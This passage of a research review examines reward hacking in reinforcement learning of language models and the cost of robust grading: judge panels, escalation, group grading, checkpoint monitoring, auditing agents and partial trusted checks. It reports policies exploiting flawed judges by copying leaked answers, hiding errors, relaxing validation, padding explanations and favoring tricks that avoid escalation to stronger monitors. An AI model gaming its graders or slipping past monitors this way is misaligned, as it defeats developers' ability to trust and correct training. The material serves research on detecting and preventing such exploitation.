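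Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training them. In six, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that one factor alone would predict the wrong pattern. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit, and exploitation began in the first half of the predicted range of steps. In the other four runs, a rule rejected one of the patterns, and exposure predicted the exploited pattern in three. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy switched to another.

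Wang's experiments, described earlier, allow a rough check on a more natural loophole, an ordinary wrong solution that looks right. One can multiply the number of wrong answers per step by the judge's initial false-positive rate and by the number of steps before that rate had risen 30% of the way to 100%. Across the 12 pairings of policy and judge, this gives about 220 to 610 wrongly accepted answers, close to the figure of 280 above. The agreement may be partly luck, since Wang used a different batch size, learning rate and definition of onset.

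### Why accuracy on a fixed test can mislead

Two of the judges in the exposure study differ mainly in training. One is a small reasoning model, and the other is the same model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. On the policy's ordinary responses, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns 63% and 61% of the time, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. The same weakness may also explain why a policy exploited the fine-tuned checker in *From Accuracy to Robustness* but not the model it came from.

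Across the 24 runs, which paired each of four judges with each of two sets of problems, static accuracy (accuracy on a fixed set of responses) ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Exposure did so 97% of the time.

Wang found a fixed test more useful. Judges that better separated correct from incorrect solutions before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers late in training (rank correlation −0.69 over the 12 pairings). The two results are compatible because the policies in Wang's runs exploited fluent wrong solutions, which were in the test, while the planted patterns were almost absent from the responses that Lyu and colleagues used to measure accuracy. Even in Wang's runs, two judges with nearly equal test scores could differ considerably in how soon and how deeply policies exploited them.

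The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute the true reasons for every decision, so they knew the correct reward for each rollout. Before training, they measured how often each faulty grader ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low.

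Graders that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored too low, for the same amount of misranking that reached the updates. A replication in different software gave a ratio of 3.2, but with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction is better established than the size. One language-model judge preferred the worse explanation 9% of the time and scored slightly too low on average. The policy trained on its grades did about as well as policies trained on perfect grades.

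A developer preparing a long run would learn more from testing judges on outputs a policy might use to exploit them than from measuring the judges' average accuracy, even if that accuracy is high.

### What a hundredfold longer run would need

The timing formula suggests how much better a judge must be for a longer run, although nobody has tested this extrapolation. For a run of T steps to end before exploitation starts, every pattern's exposure must stay below about 280/T. If a run is a hundred times as long and the policy produces a pattern at the same rate, the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern must be a hundred times lower.

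If a panel must be unanimous and its judges err independently, m more judges that each accept the pattern with probability f multiply its false-positive rate by fᵐ. A hundredfold reduction therefore takes

$$m = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln (1/f)}$$

more judges. The next table gives m for different increases in the number of rollouts, with the number of steps growing in proportion. The first three acceptance rates are ones that Lyu and colleagues measured for single judges.

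| Each judge accepts the pattern | 10 times the rollouts | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.7 | 9.3 | 14.0 |
| 37% | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 13% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

A panel needs about nine more judges if each one accepts the pattern 61% of the time, but only one or two more if each accepts it 5% of the time. The number grows with the logarithm of the run's length, as in the best-of-K bound, but the judges' starting quality determines how many more are needed for each tenfold increase.

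Suppose each judge is as large as the policy and writes half as many tokens as the rollout contains. One judge then takes 27% of a run's compute. Going from one judge to ten raises the judges' share to 79% and multiplies the total compute per rollout by about 3.5, so a ten-judge run with a hundred times as many rollouts would use about 350 times as much compute as the original one-judge run. With three judges, the share would be 53%, and the larger run would use about 155 times as much compute as the original.

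Replacing a judge can reduce false positives more than adding several. One of the seven judges in the exposure study, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained to classify answers as correct or incorrect, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. A panel that requires unanimity can't accept a pattern more often than any of its members does. Adding this model to a judge that accepts a pattern 61% of the time would therefore cut the false-positive rate for that pattern at least 150-fold, even if their errors were correlated. That calculation applies only to the known patterns, and the model needs the correct answer for comparison.

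#### One shared loophole

The table doesn't hold if the judges share a loophole. Suppose each judge accepts a pattern 5% of the time, but on 1% of prompts they all accept it, perhaps because the question's wording leads them to the same error. Two judges then both accept the pattern 1.16% of the time, three all accept it 1.01% of the time, and adding more judges can't bring the rate below 1%. The panel can support a run five times as long as a single judge can, but not one a hundred times as long.

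Actual panels can do worse than this. In Zhou's panel, adding two judges to the strictest one lowered acceptance of wrong answers only from 57% to 55%, which by the same arithmetic would allow a run about 4% longer. The exposure study also suggests that judges share weaknesses, since judges with 1.5, 7 and 35 billion parameters each accepted the same stray symbol on 63% to 85% of problems.

#### Correct answers that the panel rejects

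Requiring unanimity also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 90% of correct answers, three judges together accept 73% and ten accept 35%. This slows training, because the learning signal is proportional to J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, as Gupta and Joshi explain.

If each judge also accepts 10% of ordinary wrong answers, J is 0.80 with one judge, 0.73 with three and 0.35 with ten. To learn as much as it would with one judge, the policy would need about 10% more steps with three judges and about 2.3 times as many with ten. The extra steps with ten judges give the policy more time to find the loophole. Offsetting them would take nearly two more judges that each accept the pattern 61% of the time, and these would reject still more correct answers.

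Rejecting some correct answers may still be worthwhile, because false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues also found this.

### Where the extrapolation may fail

The exposure study tested one small policy for 300 steps, using patterns that the researchers planted. Without planting, the 14 patterns had a combined exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. The timing formula would put the onset of exploitation at roughly step 10,000, about the length of the DeepSeek run described at the start. It is unknown whether a pattern that rare would survive that long. Planted patterns tended to fade unless the judge accepted them, so some loopholes may disappear before the policy collects enough rewards.

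Short experiments can also miss exploits that appear late. In the two settings where Wang and colleagues saw no exploitation, they suspect the policy produced the rewarded feature too rarely to find the exploit in the time available. The unjustified refusals that Liu and colleagues observed took hold only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit with a higher false-positive rate later replaced or joined the one that had won first. In three of those six, the second exploit's exposure before training had been between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any exploit that won first. Exposure measured only before training therefore becomes less informative as a run continues, and a developer would need to measure it again on the current policy.

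**Hard prompts.** All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. On problems it solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. GRPO explains much of this difference. If a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so a successful trick earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the gap. If the prompts stay the same, the danger of exploitation may shrink as the policy improves, but developers who keep adding harder prompts so that the policy still has something to learn would keep that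 danger high.

This also suggests that the hundredfold rule may be stricter than necessary. Training favors a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses, because otherwise its average advantage is negative. In one run, a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time did not spread when the judge accepted 26% of all responses.

Suppose a policy solves 17% of its problems, and each judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 61% of outputs with the pattern, and no other wrong answers. If five independent judges must all agree, they accept 8.4% of outputs with the pattern and about 10% of the policy's other responses. Five judges, rather than ten, would then be enough to make the pattern less common, however long the run lasted. But these rates are averages across prompts. On prompts the policy never solves, every response without the pattern fails, so any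 accepted output with the pattern has a positive advantage.

**Steps and batch size.** A run can produce more rollouts by taking more steps or by using larger batches. Every run in the exposure study used 256 responses per step, so the results can't separate the two. The population-genetics formula from the first section depends on the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, not their number. By that formula, a tenfold larger batch would not make a common exploit spread in fewer steps, though it would make a very rare one more likely to appear. The extrapolation is therefore safer for longer runs than for larger batches.

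**Graders that change during training.** The calculation assumes a fixed grader. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a developer retrains the reward model on fresh outputs k times, at equal distances. Each round covers a distance of d/k, and adding the k rounds gives

$$R = d\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

Retraining adds βd ln k to the reference score, where d is the distance the run covers and k is the number of reward models. If k grows in proportion to d, ln(d/k) stays constant and the score keeps rising instead of peaking. A run that goes ten times as far would then need ten times as many reward models, each trained on new labels. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. The result must fail once the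 rounds become very short.

### Do more capable policies need stronger graders?

A stronger policy might find more loopholes, or it might exploit them less because it can earn reward by doing the task well. In direct comparisons, policy size mostly has little effect. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but both reached their peak reference score at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and reference scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same rise in exploitation for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under a weak judge.

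Wang designed a test to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and policy. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge has a larger gap than a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. If protection came from the gap, exploitation should have started no earlier in the first pair, but it started 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison pointed the same way. But with only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, and the effect of policy size under the same judge was mixed.

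Other evidence suggests capability does matter. When Wang and colleagues asked their 4-billion-parameter policy directly for the four features they later rewarded, it produced three of them at least 95% of the time but the fourth, a strict format, only 66% of the time. The policy's exploitation of the format also grew unusually slowly during training. A policy that could follow the format easily would probably have exploited it faster.

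Arunkumar and colleagues varied only how well a policy could do its task before reinforcement learning. When the policy started with a score of 0.67, training on a flawed grader did not clearly hurt it compared with training on perfect grades. When it started at 0.76, the same grader lowered its score by 0.087 points, as the policy learned to pad its explanations. Wang also cites Pan and colleagues, who found that more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes abruptly once they passed a threshold. Another study Wang cites, by Kenton and colleagues, found that exploitation was worst when the judge was weaker than the policy.

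These findings are consistent if a policy's size matters mainly because it affects what the policy can write. A larger policy changes little when smaller ones can already write the exploit, as with the partial answers that the weak medical judge accepted. Size matters when the exploit is hard to write, such as a long argument with a hidden flaw or code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

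The studies that found little effect used policies with at most 32 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues used reward models with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy did not exploit even the 12-million-parameter model more than the smaller policy did, although that model was far smaller than both policies. But they warned that their curves may break down once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not. Wang tested one judge that was smaller than its policy, but it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study did not test a clearly weaker judge. None of these measurements covers frontier models, and the studies Wang cites suggest that a judge weaker than its policy would need more protection than the formulas here imply.

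## Ways to lower the price of robust grading

Strong judges use the most compute when they grade every rollout. Developers can reduce this by using them only on doubtful cases, on whole groups of rollouts at once, at checkpoints or before training starts. Each of these methods leaves some outputs without a careful check, and training may push the policy towards those outputs.

### Escalating uncertain cases

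In escalation, a cheap judge grades every rollout and a strong judge regrades the ones the cheap judge is unsure about. If the system escalates a share p of rollouts, the expected cost per rollout is

$$C_{\text{cheap}} + p\,C_{\text{strong}}$$

If the weak judge's price is 1 per item, the strong judge's is 20, and 10% of items are escalated, the average price per item is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, or 15% of the price of using the strong judge for every item. Escalation stops saving money when 95% of items are escalated.

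The system also needs a way to detect when the cheap judge's scores are unreliable. Lail and Markham had GPT-5.4 mini score each RewardBench 2 answer eight times and used the spread of the scores as a signal, but it predicted errors only weakly. Given one wrongly judged case and one correctly judged case, both chosen at random, the wrongly judged case had the larger spread about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

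One of their versions called GPT-5.4 more often on answers where the mini model's scores varied more. The table compares it with methods that treat every answer alike, with prices shown relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer. The price of two GPT-5.4 calls is estimated from the price of eight.

| Method | Accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5.4 call | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| GPT-5.4 calls varied by uncertainty | 74.9% | 1.6× |
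| Two GPT-5.4 calls | 77.3% | About 1.6× |
| Eight mini calls | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| Eight mini calls, one-sentence criterion added | 81.5% | 1.2× |

The escalation result comes from about 340 held-out examples and has a margin of error of 4.7 points, so some of these gaps could be chance. Still, escalation showed no advantage over spending the same money evenly. The uncertainty signal required eight mini calls, which already cost more than one GPT-5.4 call. Replacing the scores of only some answers also rarely changed which of the four won.

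Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, had more success with pairs of answers. They trained a reward model that predicts how much better one answer is than another and, in the same forward pass, estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If the pair is too unfamiliar, a reasoning judge decides which answer is better or declares a tie. The system can mix the two kinds of verdict because a rollout's advantage depends only on its average lead over the other K − 1 rollouts in its group:

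$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(r_i - r_j)$$

This signal separates unfamiliar pairs from close ones. A strong judge can help with an answer unlike anything in the reward model's training data, but it may add little when two familiar answers are about equally good. On the hard part of one benchmark, a leading reward model picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 picked it 78.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number of random pairs, both on benchmarks and in the quality of the trained policy.

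#### Confident mistakes

Escalating unsure cases to a stronger judge fails when the low-compute judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the low-compute judge accepts each of two tricks 60% of the time, and the stronger judge accepts each 5% of the time. Trick A makes the low-compute judge unsure in 90% of cases, and trick B does so in 5%. If escalation doesn't depend on the low-compute judge's verdict, the system accepts trick A 10.5% of the time and trick B 57% of the time. Training would favor trick B because it usually avoids escalation.

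Tracking compute use would not reveal the problem, because grading would use less compute as exploitation spread. If the policy came to rely on that trick, the escalation rate would drop from 10% to 5% and the compute per rollout from 3 units to 2. Zhai and colleagues' uncertainty signal, disagreement between adapters, failed in a similar way.

A developer can also escalate a random sample of the confident verdicts. Escalating 5% of them raises the compute in the example from 3 to 3.9. If a step has 512 rollouts and 2% of them use the trick, the strong judge would grade about one of those every two steps. This is enough to warn the developer, but it won't stop the trick from earning reward.

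Another option is to escalate every acceptance, however confident. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) takes a step in this direction for policies that learn to follow instructions. It combines scripts that check format and length, a model that checks style, and a separate judge that works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it. The policy earns a reward only if all the checks pass, so a system with this rule can skip the judge when an earlier check fails. If the earlier checks use 1 unit of compute and the judge uses 20, grading uses an average of 7 units per rollout when the earlier checks accept 30% of responses and 17 when they accept 80%, so the saving shrinks as the policy improves. This approach also can't recover good answers that the earlier checks reject.

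### Grading whole groups and reusing rubrics

Xiaomi used two methods to reduce the work of grading code in MiMo-V2.6. For some tasks that the policy usually solves, an agent studies several rollouts before training and writes two rubrics for the task. One covers the quality of the solution and the other covers how the policy worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. A grader then applies the same rubrics to every later rollout, and the reward is

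$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behavior}}$$

A rollout that passes the tests and scores 0.8 and 0.5 on the rubrics earns a reward of 0.4, while one that fails the tests earns nothing. The policy can't use high rubric scores to make up for failing the tests. It might still learn to make a show of checking its work, because the behavior rubric rewards visible habits. This approach also saves only limited compute, since a grader still has to enter each rollout's environment and inspect the result.

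For most other coding tasks, one agentic grader examines all 16 rollouts for a prompt together if some passed the tests and others failed. It compares the patches, can run further tests, and ranks the passing rollouts by qualities such as precision and lack of side effects. The grader has to study the task and codebase only once per group. But 16 rollouts of this length contain about two million tokens, so it probably can't read them all in full and may miss an exploit.

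The ranking moves advantage from weaker passing rollouts to better ones. Each passing rollout gets a quality factor f between 0 and 1, and its advantage becomes

$$A'_i = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_j A_j}$$

where the sums cover the passing rollouts. Suppose two rollouts out of four pass. Xiaomi subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread, so both start with an advantage of 0.5. If their quality factors are 1 and 0.5, the new advantages are 0.67 and 0.33.

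If the grader confirms that a rollout copied a leaked answer, it sets that rollout's reward to zero before calculating advantages. In the same group, this lowers the exploit's advantage from +0.5 to −0.25 and raises the honest solution's from +0.5 to +0.75.

#### Training with and without the group grader

Xiaomi trained the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks with and without the group grader. Without it, rollouts quickly got longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and length grew slowly. Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and added settings that suited only the evaluation. Policies trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the task.

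Shortening rollouts can offset some of the cost of grading. Grading made up 12.7% of the cost of the larger model's run. If the cost of rollouts and updates is proportional to rollout length, grading added as much to the cost as making the rollouts about 15% longer would have.

#### What the 2% figure includes

Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final runs of both models. This can't be attributed to the group grader alone, because Xiaomi had already removed many opportunities for exploits. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on corrected examples of earlier exploitation. It also deleted build logs and later versions of the code that could reveal a solution, and blocked network access to published fixes. A separate agent then searched the environments and found many exploits that the cleanup had missed. The developers repeated the cleanup and search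 until the agent found none.

The comparison of training runs covers pass rates, length and patch quality but omits the exploitation rate for the run without the grader, so it doesn't show how much the grader lowered that rate. It supports the narrower claim that group grading kept rollouts shorter and patches cleaner. The 2% figure includes only exploits that the checks confirmed.

Canceling the reward for those exploits could still matter a lot. Two percent of the 25,000 rollouts in a single step is 500, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with a much smaller policy, exploitation rose sharply after a total of 234 to 804 false rewards.

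### Checking at intervals

A developer can train against a judge that needs little compute and use a strong panel only at checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues did this, with a panel of three frontier models grading answers to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. In a run with 512 rollouts per step, the policy would produce 12,800 rollouts between checks. Grading the 300 test answers takes 2.3% as many panel calls as grading every rollout.

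The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end of training, so a developer watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop. The panel's scores peaked much earlier. Checking with the panel doesn't prevent exploitation, but it can reveal it, and a developer who saves the policy at each checkpoint can then go back to the version the panel scored highest. The checks still miss errors that the panel shares with the training judge.

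#### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a stopping signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble the answers it gives when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The system then calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers with the rubric, ℓ_rubric, and without it, ℓ_prompt:

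$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. If the policy starts to exploit the judge's mistakes instead, the answers it writes without the rubric stop getting closer to those it writes with it.

In four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The gap stopped improving partway through training under the weak judge but improved until the end under the strong one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern under the weak judge.

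This method saves judge calls but requires many extra answers. In the 512-rollout example, generating 3,000 answers every 25 steps would add 23% to the number of rollouts, though not to the updates. A developer could reduce this by using fewer prompts, but the signal would be noisier.

The gap also can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving even though judges without the rubric rated the final policy worse than the starting model. Each setting had only one training run, so the timing could vary more than these results suggest.

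#### Agents that read the training outputs

Wang and colleagues built an auditing agent that reads the prompts, outputs, rubrics and scores from a training run but isn't told which part of the score came from the planted bonus. The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, and writes code to count how often the shortcut appears. It then narrows down the step at which exploitation began, and doesn't flag the run if the evidence fails to support the proposed shortcut.

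The table shows how well different detectors located the start of exploitation in six runs. Each detector's error is the total number of steps by which its estimates fell outside the reference intervals.

| Detector | Runs detected | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent, best version | 6 of 6 | 11 steps |
| Auditing agent, second version | 6 of 6 | 20 steps |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent, with four different models | 6 of 6 | 80 to 329 steps |
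| Monitors that judge each step separately | 3 of 6 | 172 to 255 steps, detected runs only |

Comparing steps helps because it can reveal a steady rise in self-praise over hundreds of steps, even though any single answer may look harmless. But each of these six runs contained one planted shortcut in a 4-billion-parameter policy, and several subtle exploits at once would be harder to separate. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't measure false alarms. The agent also needs some later outputs for comparison, so an exploit may already have spread by the time the agent flags it.

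### Repairing the likeliest loophole

Testing the judge before training can take less compute than monitoring afterwards. A developer samples outputs from the starting policy, looks for wrong ones that the judge accepts, and adds a rule to block the most likely exploit. One way to choose which exploit to block is Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure, which combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it.

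Such a test needs examples with known answers. Arunkumar and colleagues generated theirs with a program that controlled exactly which reasons each explanation cited. Xiaomi used a less exact method on a larger scale. A coding agent attempted each task four times, compared with the 16 attempts the policy makes each time a task appears in training. An auditing agent looked for wrong solutions that passed the tests and correct ones that failed.

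#### Repairs that remove equally many errors

Counting a judge's errors is a poor way to choose which one to fix. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer, a wrong answer shared by all the problems, and a wrong answer specific to that problem. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One blocked the shared wrong answer, and the other blocked all the specific ones.

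| Learning rate | Accuracy gap in favor of blocking the shared answer |
|---|---|
| 0.001, the rate a developer would choose from the checker's scores | 8 ± 2 points |
| 0.003 | 38 ± 9 points |

At the lower rate, accuracy was 98.7% after blocking the shared answer and 90.9% after blocking the specific ones. The checker's average reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching the reward would not have noticed the difference.

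The shared answer did more damage because all the problems use the same model weights. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer more likely on other problems too. When the checker rejects it, the update makes it less likely on other problems. In Li and colleagues' simplified analysis, this effect favors a wrong answer if the share of its probability on problems where the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, a wrong answer with 80% of its probability on such problems tends to spread, and one with 20% tends to fade. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

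This suggests fixing a phrase that fools the developer's judge on every prompt before fixing a hundred unrelated mistakes. But the model had only about 100,000 parameters, the researchers planted the wrong answers, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the learning rate. The 38 points are therefore a reason to be wary of relying on error counts, but not an estimate for large models.

#### Rules around a model judge

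Rules can also handle the parts of grading that don't need a model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use phone apps such as email and calendars. Its verifier checks every action that changes something against a list of required actions. Rules check exact details such as contact IDs, the order of dependent actions and their timing. A model judges only flexible text, such as the wording of a message, with added checks against exploitation.

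In a test on 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53% for a model judge alone. The verifier also accepted 95% of the correct runs, while the model judge accepted 83%. The verifier's rules use almost no model compute, but people have to write the required actions for each task. Because the test used fixed runs, it doesn't show how accurate the verifier would be against a policy trained to exploit it.

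Blocking known patterns leaves unknown ones open, and Lyu and colleagues' policy soon switched to another.

### Trusted checks on part of the data

A trusted check is one that doesn't share the judge's mistakes, such as a known answer or a careful human review. Using it on only part of the data can still change what the policy learns.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why some outside information is necessary. Training responds to the grader's verdicts, whether or not they are correct, so a run in which every accepted answer is right can produce exactly the same record as one in which many are wrong. The paper proves that no monitor limited to this record can tell the two cases apart, even if it sees the policy's weights and probabilities. The auditing agent described above could succeed because it used its own knowledge of what a good answer looks like, which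 makes it in effect another judge with its own blind spots.

In one experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

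Moya and colleagues then audited some of the accepted answers and changed the update in three steps:

1. From the accepted answers that the audit found wrong, calculate the change in weights that would make them less likely.
2. Remove the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
3. Add the rest to the ordinary update.

If the grader accepts every correct answer, the probability taken from wrong answers it had accepted goes to correct ones. Auditing every accepted answer led to 97.2% accuracy, and auditing a quarter of them led to 95.2%, only 2 points lower. This was an easy case for partial auditing, because most of the errors came from copying the hint and a few examples were enough to expose the copying. Rare or varied errors would need more audits.

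#### How much coverage is enough

A simpler method is to replace the judge's verdict with the trusted one wherever a trusted check is available. Suppose trusted checks cover a share c of prompts and always reject a certain trick, while the judge accepts it with probability f on the other prompts. If an honest attempt earns an average reward of a, the trick earns less when

$$(1-c)\,f < a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > 1 - \frac{a}{f}$$

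Hard prompts need more coverage by checks. If a trick always fools the judge, the checks must cover over 30% of prompts when honest attempts succeed 70% of the time, and over 70% when they succeed only 30% of the time.

Yet in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, giving the judge the correct answers to just 1% of problems largely prevented the collapse. The reward formula may explain this. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would answer "Yes", which heavily penalizes a confident rejection. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% adds only 0.10 to the reward, while a probability of one in a million gives a reward of −13.8. Even if such rejections occurred on only 1% of problems, the average loss of about 0.14 would outweigh the gain. Rentschler and Roberts instead suggest that the known answers anchored the judge's idea of correctness. Both explanations could be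 true, since in this run the policy was its own judge.

A developer who uses pass-or-fail rewards could imitate this with a large penalty for every trick the trusted check catches. At 5% coverage and a 30% success rate, the penalty would have to exceed 13. Standard GRPO would weaken that penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards limits any advantage in a group of 16 to about ±3.9. Rentschler and Roberts left out that division.

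### Comparing the methods

| Method | Added cost | Errors it can catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Escalation rate × strong judge's price | Those the cheap judge is unsure about | Mixed: no advantage over even spending on RewardBench 2, but better than random escalation in training |
| Reused rubrics | One analysis per task, plus a grader for each rollout | Poor work that passes the tests | Weak: no separate test |
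| Group grading | One agentic grader per group with mixed results | Copied answers and poor patches | Moderate for patch quality, weak for exploitation |
| Panel at checkpoints | About 2% of the panel calls needed for every rollout, in the example above | Errors the panel doesn't share | Moderate: clear results, but one run per setting |
| Self-internalization gap | Thousands of extra answers per check, no judge calls | Departures from the rubric, but not faults it omits | Moderate: similar results in several runs from one study |
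| Auditing agent | One investigation of the training outputs | Shortcuts that become more common over time | Limited: six runs with one planted shortcut each |
| Targeted repair | Testing before training, then almost nothing per rollout | Known loopholes | Moderate for predicting the first exploit, weak for the 38-point gap |
| Partial trusted checks | Share of data covered × price of a trusted check | Any error the trusted check detects, including those all judges share | Promising: large effects in two small experiments |
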